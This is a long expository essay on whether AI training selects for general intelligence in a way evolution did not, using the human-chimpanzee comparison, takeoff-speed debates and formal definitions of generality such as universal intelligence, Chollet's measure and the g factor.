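# General intelligence, and whether AI systems are optimised for it in a way evolution never was

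## The argument from chimpanzees to AI, and the terms it uses

People who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have few precedents, and they often use the evolution of the human mind as one. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024) puts it at about 7 million. Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas, because the ancestors of gorillas had branched off well before that, yet only humans build nuclear power plants.

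The power plant is a useful example because it requires many separate skills, including nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and heat management. Early humans never had to design reactors, so evolution never selected for skill at it. Yet a brain that evolved among people who made stone tools and kept track of their rivals can also do nuclear engineering, given enough schooling and knowledge passed down from earlier generations.

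The simplest argument from this to AI is a plain analogy. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, states it in order to examine it: humans became much more capable within a few million years of leaving the chimpanzee line, very quickly by the standard of what came before, so AI systems may at some point do the same. A more careful version rests on a difference between the two cases. In numbered form it runs:

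1. Humans are far more general than chimpanzees.
2. The biological difference between the two species is small beside the difference in what they have achieved.
3. Evolution was not selecting for generality.
4. AI developers are.
5. So AI progress will have a different shape from the evolution of intelligence.

Generality here means how widely and evenly an agent's ability extends across kinds of task. Capability means the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, however wide or narrow their range. A chess program, for example, is very capable but has almost no generality. General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, at many different kinds of task. This is a working definition, and there are several more exact ones.

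The conclusion leaves open whether the "different shape" would be smoother or more abrupt, and people have used much the same premises to argue for each. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano expects AI to improve without a sudden leap. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a leap is quite likely, and argued for this from the chimpanzee comparison in 2008 and 2021.

Step 2 is the loosest of the five, since nobody has a scale for comparing differences in DNA with differences in engineering. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) said that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA, but such figures depend heavily on what one counts. When Yoo and colleagues compared complete genomes from six ape species and humans, they found more divergence than earlier work had estimated, with between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome having no simple one-to-one match. Much of that lies in repetitive stretches that are hard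 to align. In the same genomes, they found counterparts for at least 99% of human genes. They also list a few genes that only humans have and that researchers link to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

The argument depends on how many genetic changes made the difference to the mind and how hard they were to evolve, and none of these percentages quite measures that. A handful of genes active in the growing brain could matter more than millions of letters of repeated sequence. Six million years is also about 240,000 generations, at 25 years each, so it is not short by every measure.

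### Natural selection and its target

Natural selection happens when individuals differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The variants that leave more offspring become more common, and over many generations the population changes without anyone planning the result.

The selection target of such a process is the property that determines what it keeps, which for natural selection is reproductive success. A by-product is something that arises from selection for something else. For example, selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and blood is red because haemoglobin happens to be red. According to Step 3, human generality is a by-product, or at least some way from the target. Selection has no foresight, so no gene can have spread because its carriers' remote descendants would need to understand neutrons.

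Getting from steps 3 and 4 to step 5 requires a further premise, that a property changes in a different pattern when selection targets it than when it does not. Christiano supplies this premise in a passage that Ngo quotes at length. He argues that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", while traits off that metric can change extremely fast. He compares this to human technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time. If the premise is wrong, steps 3 and 4 can both be true without supporting any conclusion about the shape of AI progress.

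### How developers build AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow from general-purpose AI. A narrow system does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess, while a general-purpose system can do a wide variety. The report uses "general-purpose" fairly broadly, including programs that predict the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt these to several different problems in biology. A company could therefore build general-purpose AI and still be far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ.

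Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them, and each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. Programmers do not write the weights by hand. They begin with random ones and improve them by gradient descent, which works in small steps. The training program measures how wrong the network's output is on some examples; this number is the loss. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little that way. In symbols,

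w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η for the size of the step. Developers run this update over and over on fresh examples until the loss stops falling or the money runs out.

Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that both accumulate small changes according to one quantity, without anyone specifying the finished design. But their methods differ greatly. Natural selection works on variants that arise by chance and then breed more or less successfully, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction of improvement for every weight at once.

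Developers of language models apply this method in at least two stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining. The network receives some text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the one that followed. Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining runs that last weeks or months, use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and process billions or trillions of examples.

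The stage after pretraining often includes reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or actions, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward sometimes reflects what human judges prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code works.

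Training sets a model's weights according to a loss or a reward, and neither measures generality. Developers influence the weights indirectly, by choosing the text, the tasks and the rewards, and by choosing which of several trained models to build on. Ngo points out that modern systems are designed mostly by their optimisers, with human insight entering only at a high level. Step 4 is therefore harder to assess than it sounds, because "AI developers select for generality" might be true of what developers want but only partly true of the process that sets the weights.

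Developers run a model on benchmarks to see whether it has improved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare different systems, or this year's with last year's. Most claims about the pace of AI progress are based on benchmark scores, which can be misleading. The test questions may have leaked into the training text. Systems also tend to be less useful in real work than their scores suggest, a discrepancy that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

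A single score can also hide an uneven profile. The same authors report that, at the beginning of 2026, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. This is usually called jaggedness. It matters for step 4 because one would naively expect a process that really selected for generality to leave fewer such gaps.

### Takeoff, and two shapes of progress

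Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Early debate was about whether it would be fast or slow. Those terms caused much confusion, partly because even the "slow" scenarios were very fast by ordinary standards. Many writers now ask instead whether progress will be continuous or discontinuous.

Progress is continuous when it follows earlier trends, however steep, and discontinuous when it jumps well above them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* searches the history of technology for such jumps and measures each one by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once. A jump of ten to a hundred years counts as moderate.

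Suppose the best chess programs had gained 20 rating points a year for decades, and then one appeared 600 points above its predecessor. That would be a thirty-year discontinuity. Now suppose instead that the yearly gain had been doubling, from 20 points to 40, 80 and 160, and the next year brought 320. That gain would be larger than any before it but still continuous, because people could have predicted it by extending the pattern. Deciding which pattern to extend takes some judgement, so two honest people can disagree about whether a given jump was a discontinuity.

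History has cases of both gradual and abrupt progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts firearms with aircraft and nuclear weapons. Early guns were in several ways worse than crossbows, and they improved through a long series of separate inventions. Progress sped up greatly during the industrial revolution, but without any single leap. Powered flight came abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it and partly because there is little between gliding and flying. Nuclear weapons also came abruptly, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and a bomb missing one essential component does not work.

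The chimpanzee comparison serves as evidence about which of these AI resembles. Christiano starts from the view that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they are biologically something like a slightly different version of a human but have not transformed the world. Christiano in effect answers with steps 3 and 4, that evolution was not selecting for an animal that was good at technology, whereas AI developers will be trying to produce useful systems. Even so, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an outside summary of the debate, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

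Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, a point at which a few last changes to a mind make it far more powerful. He acknowledged weaknesses in this inference. Millions of years leave room for many complex adaptations in succession, so the human advantage could be their combined effect. The comparison also might not apply to minds that programmers build.

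In a long exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had optimised neither chimpanzees nor humans for generality, and agreed that progress should follow at least a somewhat different curve when people do aim for it. But unlike Christiano, he concluded that if evolution reached broad ability without optimising for it, by adding a modest number of genes to an ape, then a small change of design can open up many new kinds of task at once, and AI developers may come upon such a change too.

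Others doubt that evolution is such strong evidence in either direction. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues against inferring from human history that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable during training, which is the "sharp left turn" of the title. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, given how rare such jumps are in technology, but left the question open.

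### Why the question matters

Whether AI progress is continuous affects how much warning people will get of dangerous systems. If it is continuous, somewhat weaker systems will be in use before any that could do enormous harm, and engineers and governments will be able to see them go wrong in smaller ways. But the last system before a discontinuous jump may give little cause for alarm, just as an observer of apes six million years ago would have had no particular reason to predict that their descendants would build power stations.

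Continuous progress can still leave too little time to respond. A steep enough trend can run from the first serious accident to systems beyond anyone's control in a year or two, which is too fast for a regulator who needs five years to act. Ngo argues that completely settling the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky might change rather little about which safety research is worth doing, since even Christiano's version of takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

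Human-like intelligence has arisen only once that we know of, so forecasters who use evolution as a guide to AI are reasoning from a single case. Some lessons from that case would hold under almost any training process. Human brains show that physical systems with this breadth of ability are possible, and that they can run on about 20 watts. The speed at which the ability appeared is a much less reliable guide, because it depended on what selection favoured at the time, and according to steps 3 and 4, AI training favours something else.

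## What general intelligence means

So far, general intelligence has meant the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, at many different kinds of task. Researchers disagree about which of these abilities counts. A system can do many things because somebody prepared it for each of them, or because it learns new things easily, and the five-step argument may work for one kind of system and fail for the other. Researchers have defined general intelligence in at least five ways. Humans have it under all of these definitions, with one odd exception, but whether chess programs, chimpanzees and language models have it depends on the definition.

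### Success across environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to the idea of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this idea mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out from the observations and rewards which actions pay. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this format. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

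Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and give a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) measures success as the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

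One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an environment that gives a reward of 1/2^k in round k whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate between actions. An agent that looks two steps back learns this, but one that keeps statistics only on single actions never does. Learning quickly also matters because the early rounds give the largest rewards. After five rounds, only about 3% of the total reward remains.

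The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests already assume it. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

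No program can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. K also depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language shifts every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for the length of a long description. But the weights depend exponentially on length, so a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Two people using different languages could therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

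Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms on their measure of intelligence, which covers all computable environments. They said that it was difficult to know without experiments. Much of the human brain deals with input from human senses, and most computable environments look nothing like a savanna or an office.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

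An agent can succeed in an environment because it learned to, or because its builder put the answer in, and V is the same either way. Chollet (2019) considers this difference crucial in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task, either by writing in their own knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice.

One example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

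Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks that require it to generalise. The formula is an average over all the tasks T in some chosen scope:

I = average over T of [ ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that we place on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and P(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. Most of the meaning is in the fraction. Its terms all refer to the shortest program that would solve the task, and measure information in the same way as Legg and Hutter's K:

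- P, the priors, is the share of that program which the system already contains before training.
- E, the experience, is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, divided by the length of the program.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that is still missing once one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that gets every training example right.

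Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if greater than 0". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails. A program that stores the training examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, but is longer. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fits the training examples gets the new point wrong.

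In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other takes in information slowly and needs 1.1, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. (Experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts information again when a slow learner fails to absorb it the first time.) The quick learner is therefore four times as intelligent at this task, though both are equally skilled. The definitions also imply that GD can never be larger than 1 − P, so a system that contains the whole solution from the start scores zero.

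Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to a program from those that are new to its developers as well. A program may handle the first kind because its developers anticipated the situation and wrote in what was needed. Chollet calls the ability to handle the second kind developer-aware generalisation. Humans meet this stricter standard, because people today handle situations that none of their ancestors faced while the brain was evolving.

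Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet defines intelligence relative to a chosen scope of tasks, and recommends the range that humans deal with. Part of the reason is a theorem that no learner beats any other on average over every logically possible problem. The definition has the same practical drawback as universal intelligence, since it relies on the shortest programs, which nobody can compute. Chollet offers it as a useful guide for research, not as the one true meaning of the word. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, similarly suggests that efficient learning is certainly a sign of intelligence, but that the everyday notion is probably too sprawling to reduce to it.

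### Coverage of the human range

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. It lists people's mental abilities and checks how much of the list a machine can match. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of statistics on test scores. It has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

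| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

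Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures illustrate the method, not the current state of AI. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. Because the total is a plain sum, a system could store nothing new and still score 90% if it were perfect at the other nine abilities. The total can therefore look nearly human even when a person with the same profile would have severe amnesia.

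Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and do not present their score as a forecast of which jobs AI could take over. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance, and it proposes its own classification.

In 2023 another group of researchers, at Google DeepMind, proposed a table called "Levels of AGI" that grades systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions: performance is how a system compares with humans at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks for which it reaches "a target performance threshold". The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and a superhuman system outperforms every human. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with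 System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table, which defines a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The DeepMind scheme therefore includes the ability to learn, but as one of the tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this scheme with making generality explicit but finds the link between human percentiles and the levels underspecified. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of four basic properties of AI agents, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and use the four to profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a self-driving car. They argue that without levels of autonomy, regulators risk holding very different agents to the same standard. Degrees of generality are useful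 for a similar reason, since a system that can write, translate and program is clearly broader than a chess engine even if it cannot do everything a person can.

### The general factor

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" long before there were computers, and they meant something more specific by it. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this finding has held up across test batteries, populations and cultures. A single statistical dimension, which psychologists call the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

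To find such a factor, one calculates the correlation between every pair of tests and then looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. In the simplest case there are k tests, and every pair has the same correlation r. The share of the variation that the first dimension captures is then

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, this comes to 46%. With no correlation it would be 10%, which is what any one test contributes. Fairly modest correlations are therefore enough to produce a dominant factor.

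Researchers have proposed several explanations for the correlations. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have suggested fast processing or a particular brain network. Krakauer also lists theories that don't involve a single cause. Each test may draw on many small processes, and scores may correlate because any two tests share some of them. Or abilities may help one another grow during childhood, as reading helps with arithmetic problems. Either explanation would produce the same statistics as a single cause.

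Whatever its cause, *g* describes a population. It comes from differences between people, so a thousand identical minds would have no general factor, however versatile each was. A psychologist can give one person a score on the factor, but the score measures how well that person did compared with others, not how evenly their ability extends across tasks.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) reports a case where some individuals showed generality even though the group showed no strong general factor. The researchers gave 23 maze puzzles of varying difficulty to 496 people, and no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation. Yet some of these people were very consistent, solving the easier mazes reliably and failing only on harder ones. The researchers also note that adding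 many copies of one unusual specialist to a population can change the factor a great deal. This rarely comes up with humans, but AI systems are easy to copy, so researchers who look for a general factor in AI models have to decide which models to include in the sample.

The "general" in "general factor" also refers only to the tests in the battery. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. If people compete in a mix of running, swimming and throwing events, their results will probably correlate well enough to produce a "fitness factor". That would not mean a very fit person could cope with every physical environment, including the surface of Venus.

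### Handling tasks without training for them

Writers on takeoff usually mean something looser. When asked for a definition in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that general intelligence is a "pre-paradigmatic concept". Researchers have a rough idea of what it is, but don't know in detail how it works. Ngo compares it to energy, which people were already harnessing at the start of the industrial revolution without a precise concept of it.

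Ngo draws a useful distinction between two approaches to building AI. In the task-based approach, people optimise a system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can understand new tasks with little or no training on them by generalising from earlier experience. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a very general technology for which people still had to design the lamp, the motor and the telegraph.

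A set of a thousand specialised programs could match a generalising system on those thousand tasks, but the two would differ on a new one. So a list of what a system can do, however long, does not show which side of Ngo's line it is on.

Ngo described to Filan three aspects of general intelligence: coping with many environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. Ngo thinks they belong together because memorised rules of thumb are enough in a narrow domain, but not when environments vary widely, data is scarce or a task goes on for a long time. The system then has to get "more out of less". This is close to Chollet's idea, but it has no formula and doesn't require dividing by everything the system learned before. A person who picks up a new job in a week after thirty years of schooling and work is a good generaliser by Ngo's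 standard, whereas Chollet would want to know how much of the job they had already learned in those thirty years.

### Capability and generality as separate numbers

Most of these notions mix how much an agent can do with how its ability is spread. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate the two, and their method works for a single agent. It needs a set of tasks and a number for the difficulty of each. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent gets right. Capability is the area under this curve:

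Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

To measure generality they also calculate M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when the successes lie further out, among the harder tasks. The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

A hypothetical agent, Ada, solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Another, Ben, solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 and none above that.

| | Ada | Ben |
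|---|---|---|
| Capability Ψ | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| M | 5²/2 = 12.5 | 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25 |
| Spread S | √(25 − 25) = 0 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality Γ | infinite | 0.2 |

Ada and Ben have the same capability, but Ada's generality is as high as it can be, whereas Ben's is only 0.2. A third agent that solved everything between difficulties 5 and 10 but nothing easier would also have a capability of 5. Its spread would be √50, or about 7.1, which gives the lowest generality possible for this capability and this range of difficulty.

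When success never rises with difficulty, capability is the average difficulty limit across all kinds of task, and the formula for spread gives the standard deviation of those limits. Suppose Ben can do half of all kinds of task up to difficulty 10 and cannot do the other half at all. His limit is 10 for half the kinds and 0 for the rest, so his capability and spread are both 5. Ada has the same limit for every kind of task, so her spread is zero.

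An agent can be highly general without being very capable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which uses an earlier version of the measure, compares an agent that succeeds at every task up to difficulty 5 with one that does so only up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, though the first is plainly more capable. Generality in this sense makes an agent predictable, because its limit and the difficulty of a task are enough to tell whether it will succeed.

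An average score cannot show any of this. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes this its main objection to the usual way of ranking AI models, because ranking by the mean alone gives the same score to agents with quite different profiles.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to several sets of results. In one, 48 people and 12 programs had to find the missing letter in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the type they were designed for but failed on easy ones of other types. In a different test, which used simple environments that gave rewards, basic learning programs scored higher for generality than humans. Still, the researchers found that humans tended to be more general than the other animals and the AI systems of the time.

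The measure has two weaknesses that matter here. First, its results depend on the scale of difficulty used. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ranked programs that classify iris flowers, the most general was a type of decision tree under one scale and a support vector machine, a quite different method, under another. Choosing a scale would be much harder when comparing species, because a task that is easy for a chimpanzee may be hard for a person. Second, the measure does not distinguish a specialist from an unreliable generalist. Ben's curve would be the same whether he was excellent at half of all subjects and hopeless at the rest, or answered correctly half the time in every subject.

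### Three hard cases

A chess engine, a chimpanzee and one kind of language model show how the definitions differ. The language model was trained on nearly everything people have written. It can use any text it is given, but its weights no longer change, and it keeps almost nothing from one conversation to the next. Most of the verdicts below are what the definitions seem to imply, since nobody has calculated them.

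| Notion | Chess engine | Chimpanzee | Well-read model that learns little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success across environments | Very low | Probably above the engine | Good where patterns are short, poor where they are long |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Close to zero | Modest, and dependent on the scope | Low for anything it has read about |
| Coverage of the human range | Close to zero | Low | High, with a gap for memory |
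| General factor | No verdict on one system | No verdict on one animal | No verdict on one system |
| Handling tasks without training for them | No | To some extent | Yes for short tasks, no for ones that need weeks of learning |

The chess engine is the easiest case. Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It is superb in one environment, but that environment is fairly complex and so has little weight, and it scores almost nothing in all the others. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. For Chollet, nearly all of Deep Blue's skill is a prior. An engine that teaches itself over millions of games does learn, but Chollet's formula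 divides by all that experience, which lowers its score. Only DeepMind's levels rate a modern engine favourably, as both superhuman and narrow.

A chess engine that can do nothing else also scores low on the generality measure. If chess problems make up 1% of a large set of tasks at every difficulty up to 100, and the engine solves all of them, its capability is 1 and its spread is about 9.9, so its generality is about 0.1. An agent with the same capability that solved every task up to difficulty 1 would have infinite generality.

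How intelligent a chimpanzee appears depends largely on who chose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues test reading, mathematics and knowledge of history, where a chimpanzee can only score zero, though it could earn some marks for vision, memory and speed if somebody adapted the tests. On Chollet's definition, it might do respectably on tasks from ape life, because animals learn some things from very few examples, but poorly on human tasks. Universal intelligence avoids the choice of tasks in principle, but nobody can calculate it, and an ape would need some way to receive the observations and enter its actions.

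The notions of general intelligence differ most on the well-read model. It does very well on coverage, where it could reach 90%, and its profile resembles the one Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. It rates much lower under Chollet's definition, whether the "system" is the training process or the finished model. The training process has experience that includes a good part of everything ever written. For the finished model, all that reading counts as priors, and a task's generalisation difficulty shrinks as the priors grow, so only tasks unlike anything in the text could raise its rating much.

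Under Ngo's distinction, the model falls in between. It was not trained separately for each request people make, and it can often handle a new one from a description or a couple of examples, which is what the generalisation-based approach is meant to produce. But it would struggle with a job that takes a month to learn, because at the end of each day it would have forgotten what it learned.

### Which notion the argument needs

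The first step of the argument, that humans are far more general than chimpanzees, has to be a substantive claim about the two species. If generality means coverage of the human range, the claim is almost true by definition, because people designed the list from human abilities. The general factor cannot express the claim, because it describes how scores vary within a group and does not identify which member is more general. Universal intelligence could express it, but its inventors were unsure how well a human would do.

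The nuclear power plant example depends on the ability to handle tasks that evolution never selected for. Ngo's distinction captures this ability best, and Chollet's developer-aware generalisation gives a stricter version of it if evolution takes the place of the developer. Efficiency also matters, because humans could not have built a power plant if learning metallurgy had taken a million lifetimes of practice.

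The later steps of the argument must use "generality" in the same sense. In the claim that AI developers are selecting for generality and evolution was not, the word must still include the ability to learn new things, not just the number of things a system can already do. A company that trains a model on a thousand kinds of task and keeps the version with the best average score is selecting for coverage. It is also selecting for the ability to learn new tasks if the easiest way to do well at all thousand is to acquire something they have in common. If learning them one by one is easier, the company gets a model with a very long list of skills, and step 4 is true only of coverage, which was not the human advantage in step 1.

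## Whether generality is possible, a matter of degree, or a threshold

A company can select for the ability to learn new tasks only if such an ability exists. Some researchers deny that it does, and regard even the human mind as a collection of specialised skills. Others think minds have the ability to different degrees. A few believe a mind either has it or lacks it, in which case humans differ from chimpanzees in kind.

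### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematical argument against generality starts from a theorem about search. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* (1995), Wolpert and Macready proved that all methods of searching for a function's highest or lowest value do equally well when averaged over every possible function, so a method that does better than another on some functions must do worse on others. Wolpert also proved a version for learning from examples.

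Suppose the world consists of three points in a row, each with the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. One learner, the copier, always repeats the second label. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite. Eight patterns of labels are possible:

| Pattern | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 0 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 1 0 | wrong | right |
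| 0 1 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 0 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 0 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 1 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 1 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no cleverer rule could do better. Whatever the first two labels are, one pattern continues with 0 and another with 1, so when all eight patterns are equally likely, the first two labels don't help a learner predict the third.

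Now suppose the labels can switch at most once along the row, so that 0 1 0 and 1 0 1 never occur. The copier is right in four of the remaining six patterns and the contrarian in only two, so a little order is enough to make one learner better than the other. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that all search methods tie over a set of functions if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always produces another function in the set. The six patterns don't meet this condition, because shuffling 0 0 1 can give 0 1 0, which is not one of them.

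Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are orderly, and that even very different ones share much of their order. At most about one string of bits in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself, so random data hardly ever compress, but the real datasets they tested compressed well. They also gave image-recognition networks tables of airline delays and online clicks, rearranged as pictures. Although neighbouring pixels were unrelated, the networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones, and provably generalised to new cases. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple patterns, which is useful far outside the field a network was built for.

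This reply has limits. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails at some task that a different learner could master. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, describe algorithms that do well on all structured classification problems, but these are computable only in the limit, so someone running one on a real computer could never be sure that it had reached its final answer. No actual brain or machine can therefore be completely general. It can still be general over the orderly problems it is likely to meet, which is all that the argument from chimpanzees requires.

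### Whether humans are specialists

Even so, human beings might be much less general than they think. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that the generality people see in their own intelligence is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives chess as the main example: people are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says a $30 gadget can beat them.

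Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he described the brain as roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In his view, the brain could therefore in principle learn anything computable. He also thought it amazing that humans had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

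The point about Turing machines proves little, because an ordinary laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, and it cannot learn a board game until somebody installs a program that can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes a similar argument in reply to Hassabis. It argues that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems, and that they feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. The invention of chess is much better evidence of human generality, because evolution never selected anyone for it.

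LeCun's chess example shows that human capability is limited, but not that humans lack breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is not objectively good at chess, since it is not very hard to write a program that plays far better. But most people can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a tolerable game.

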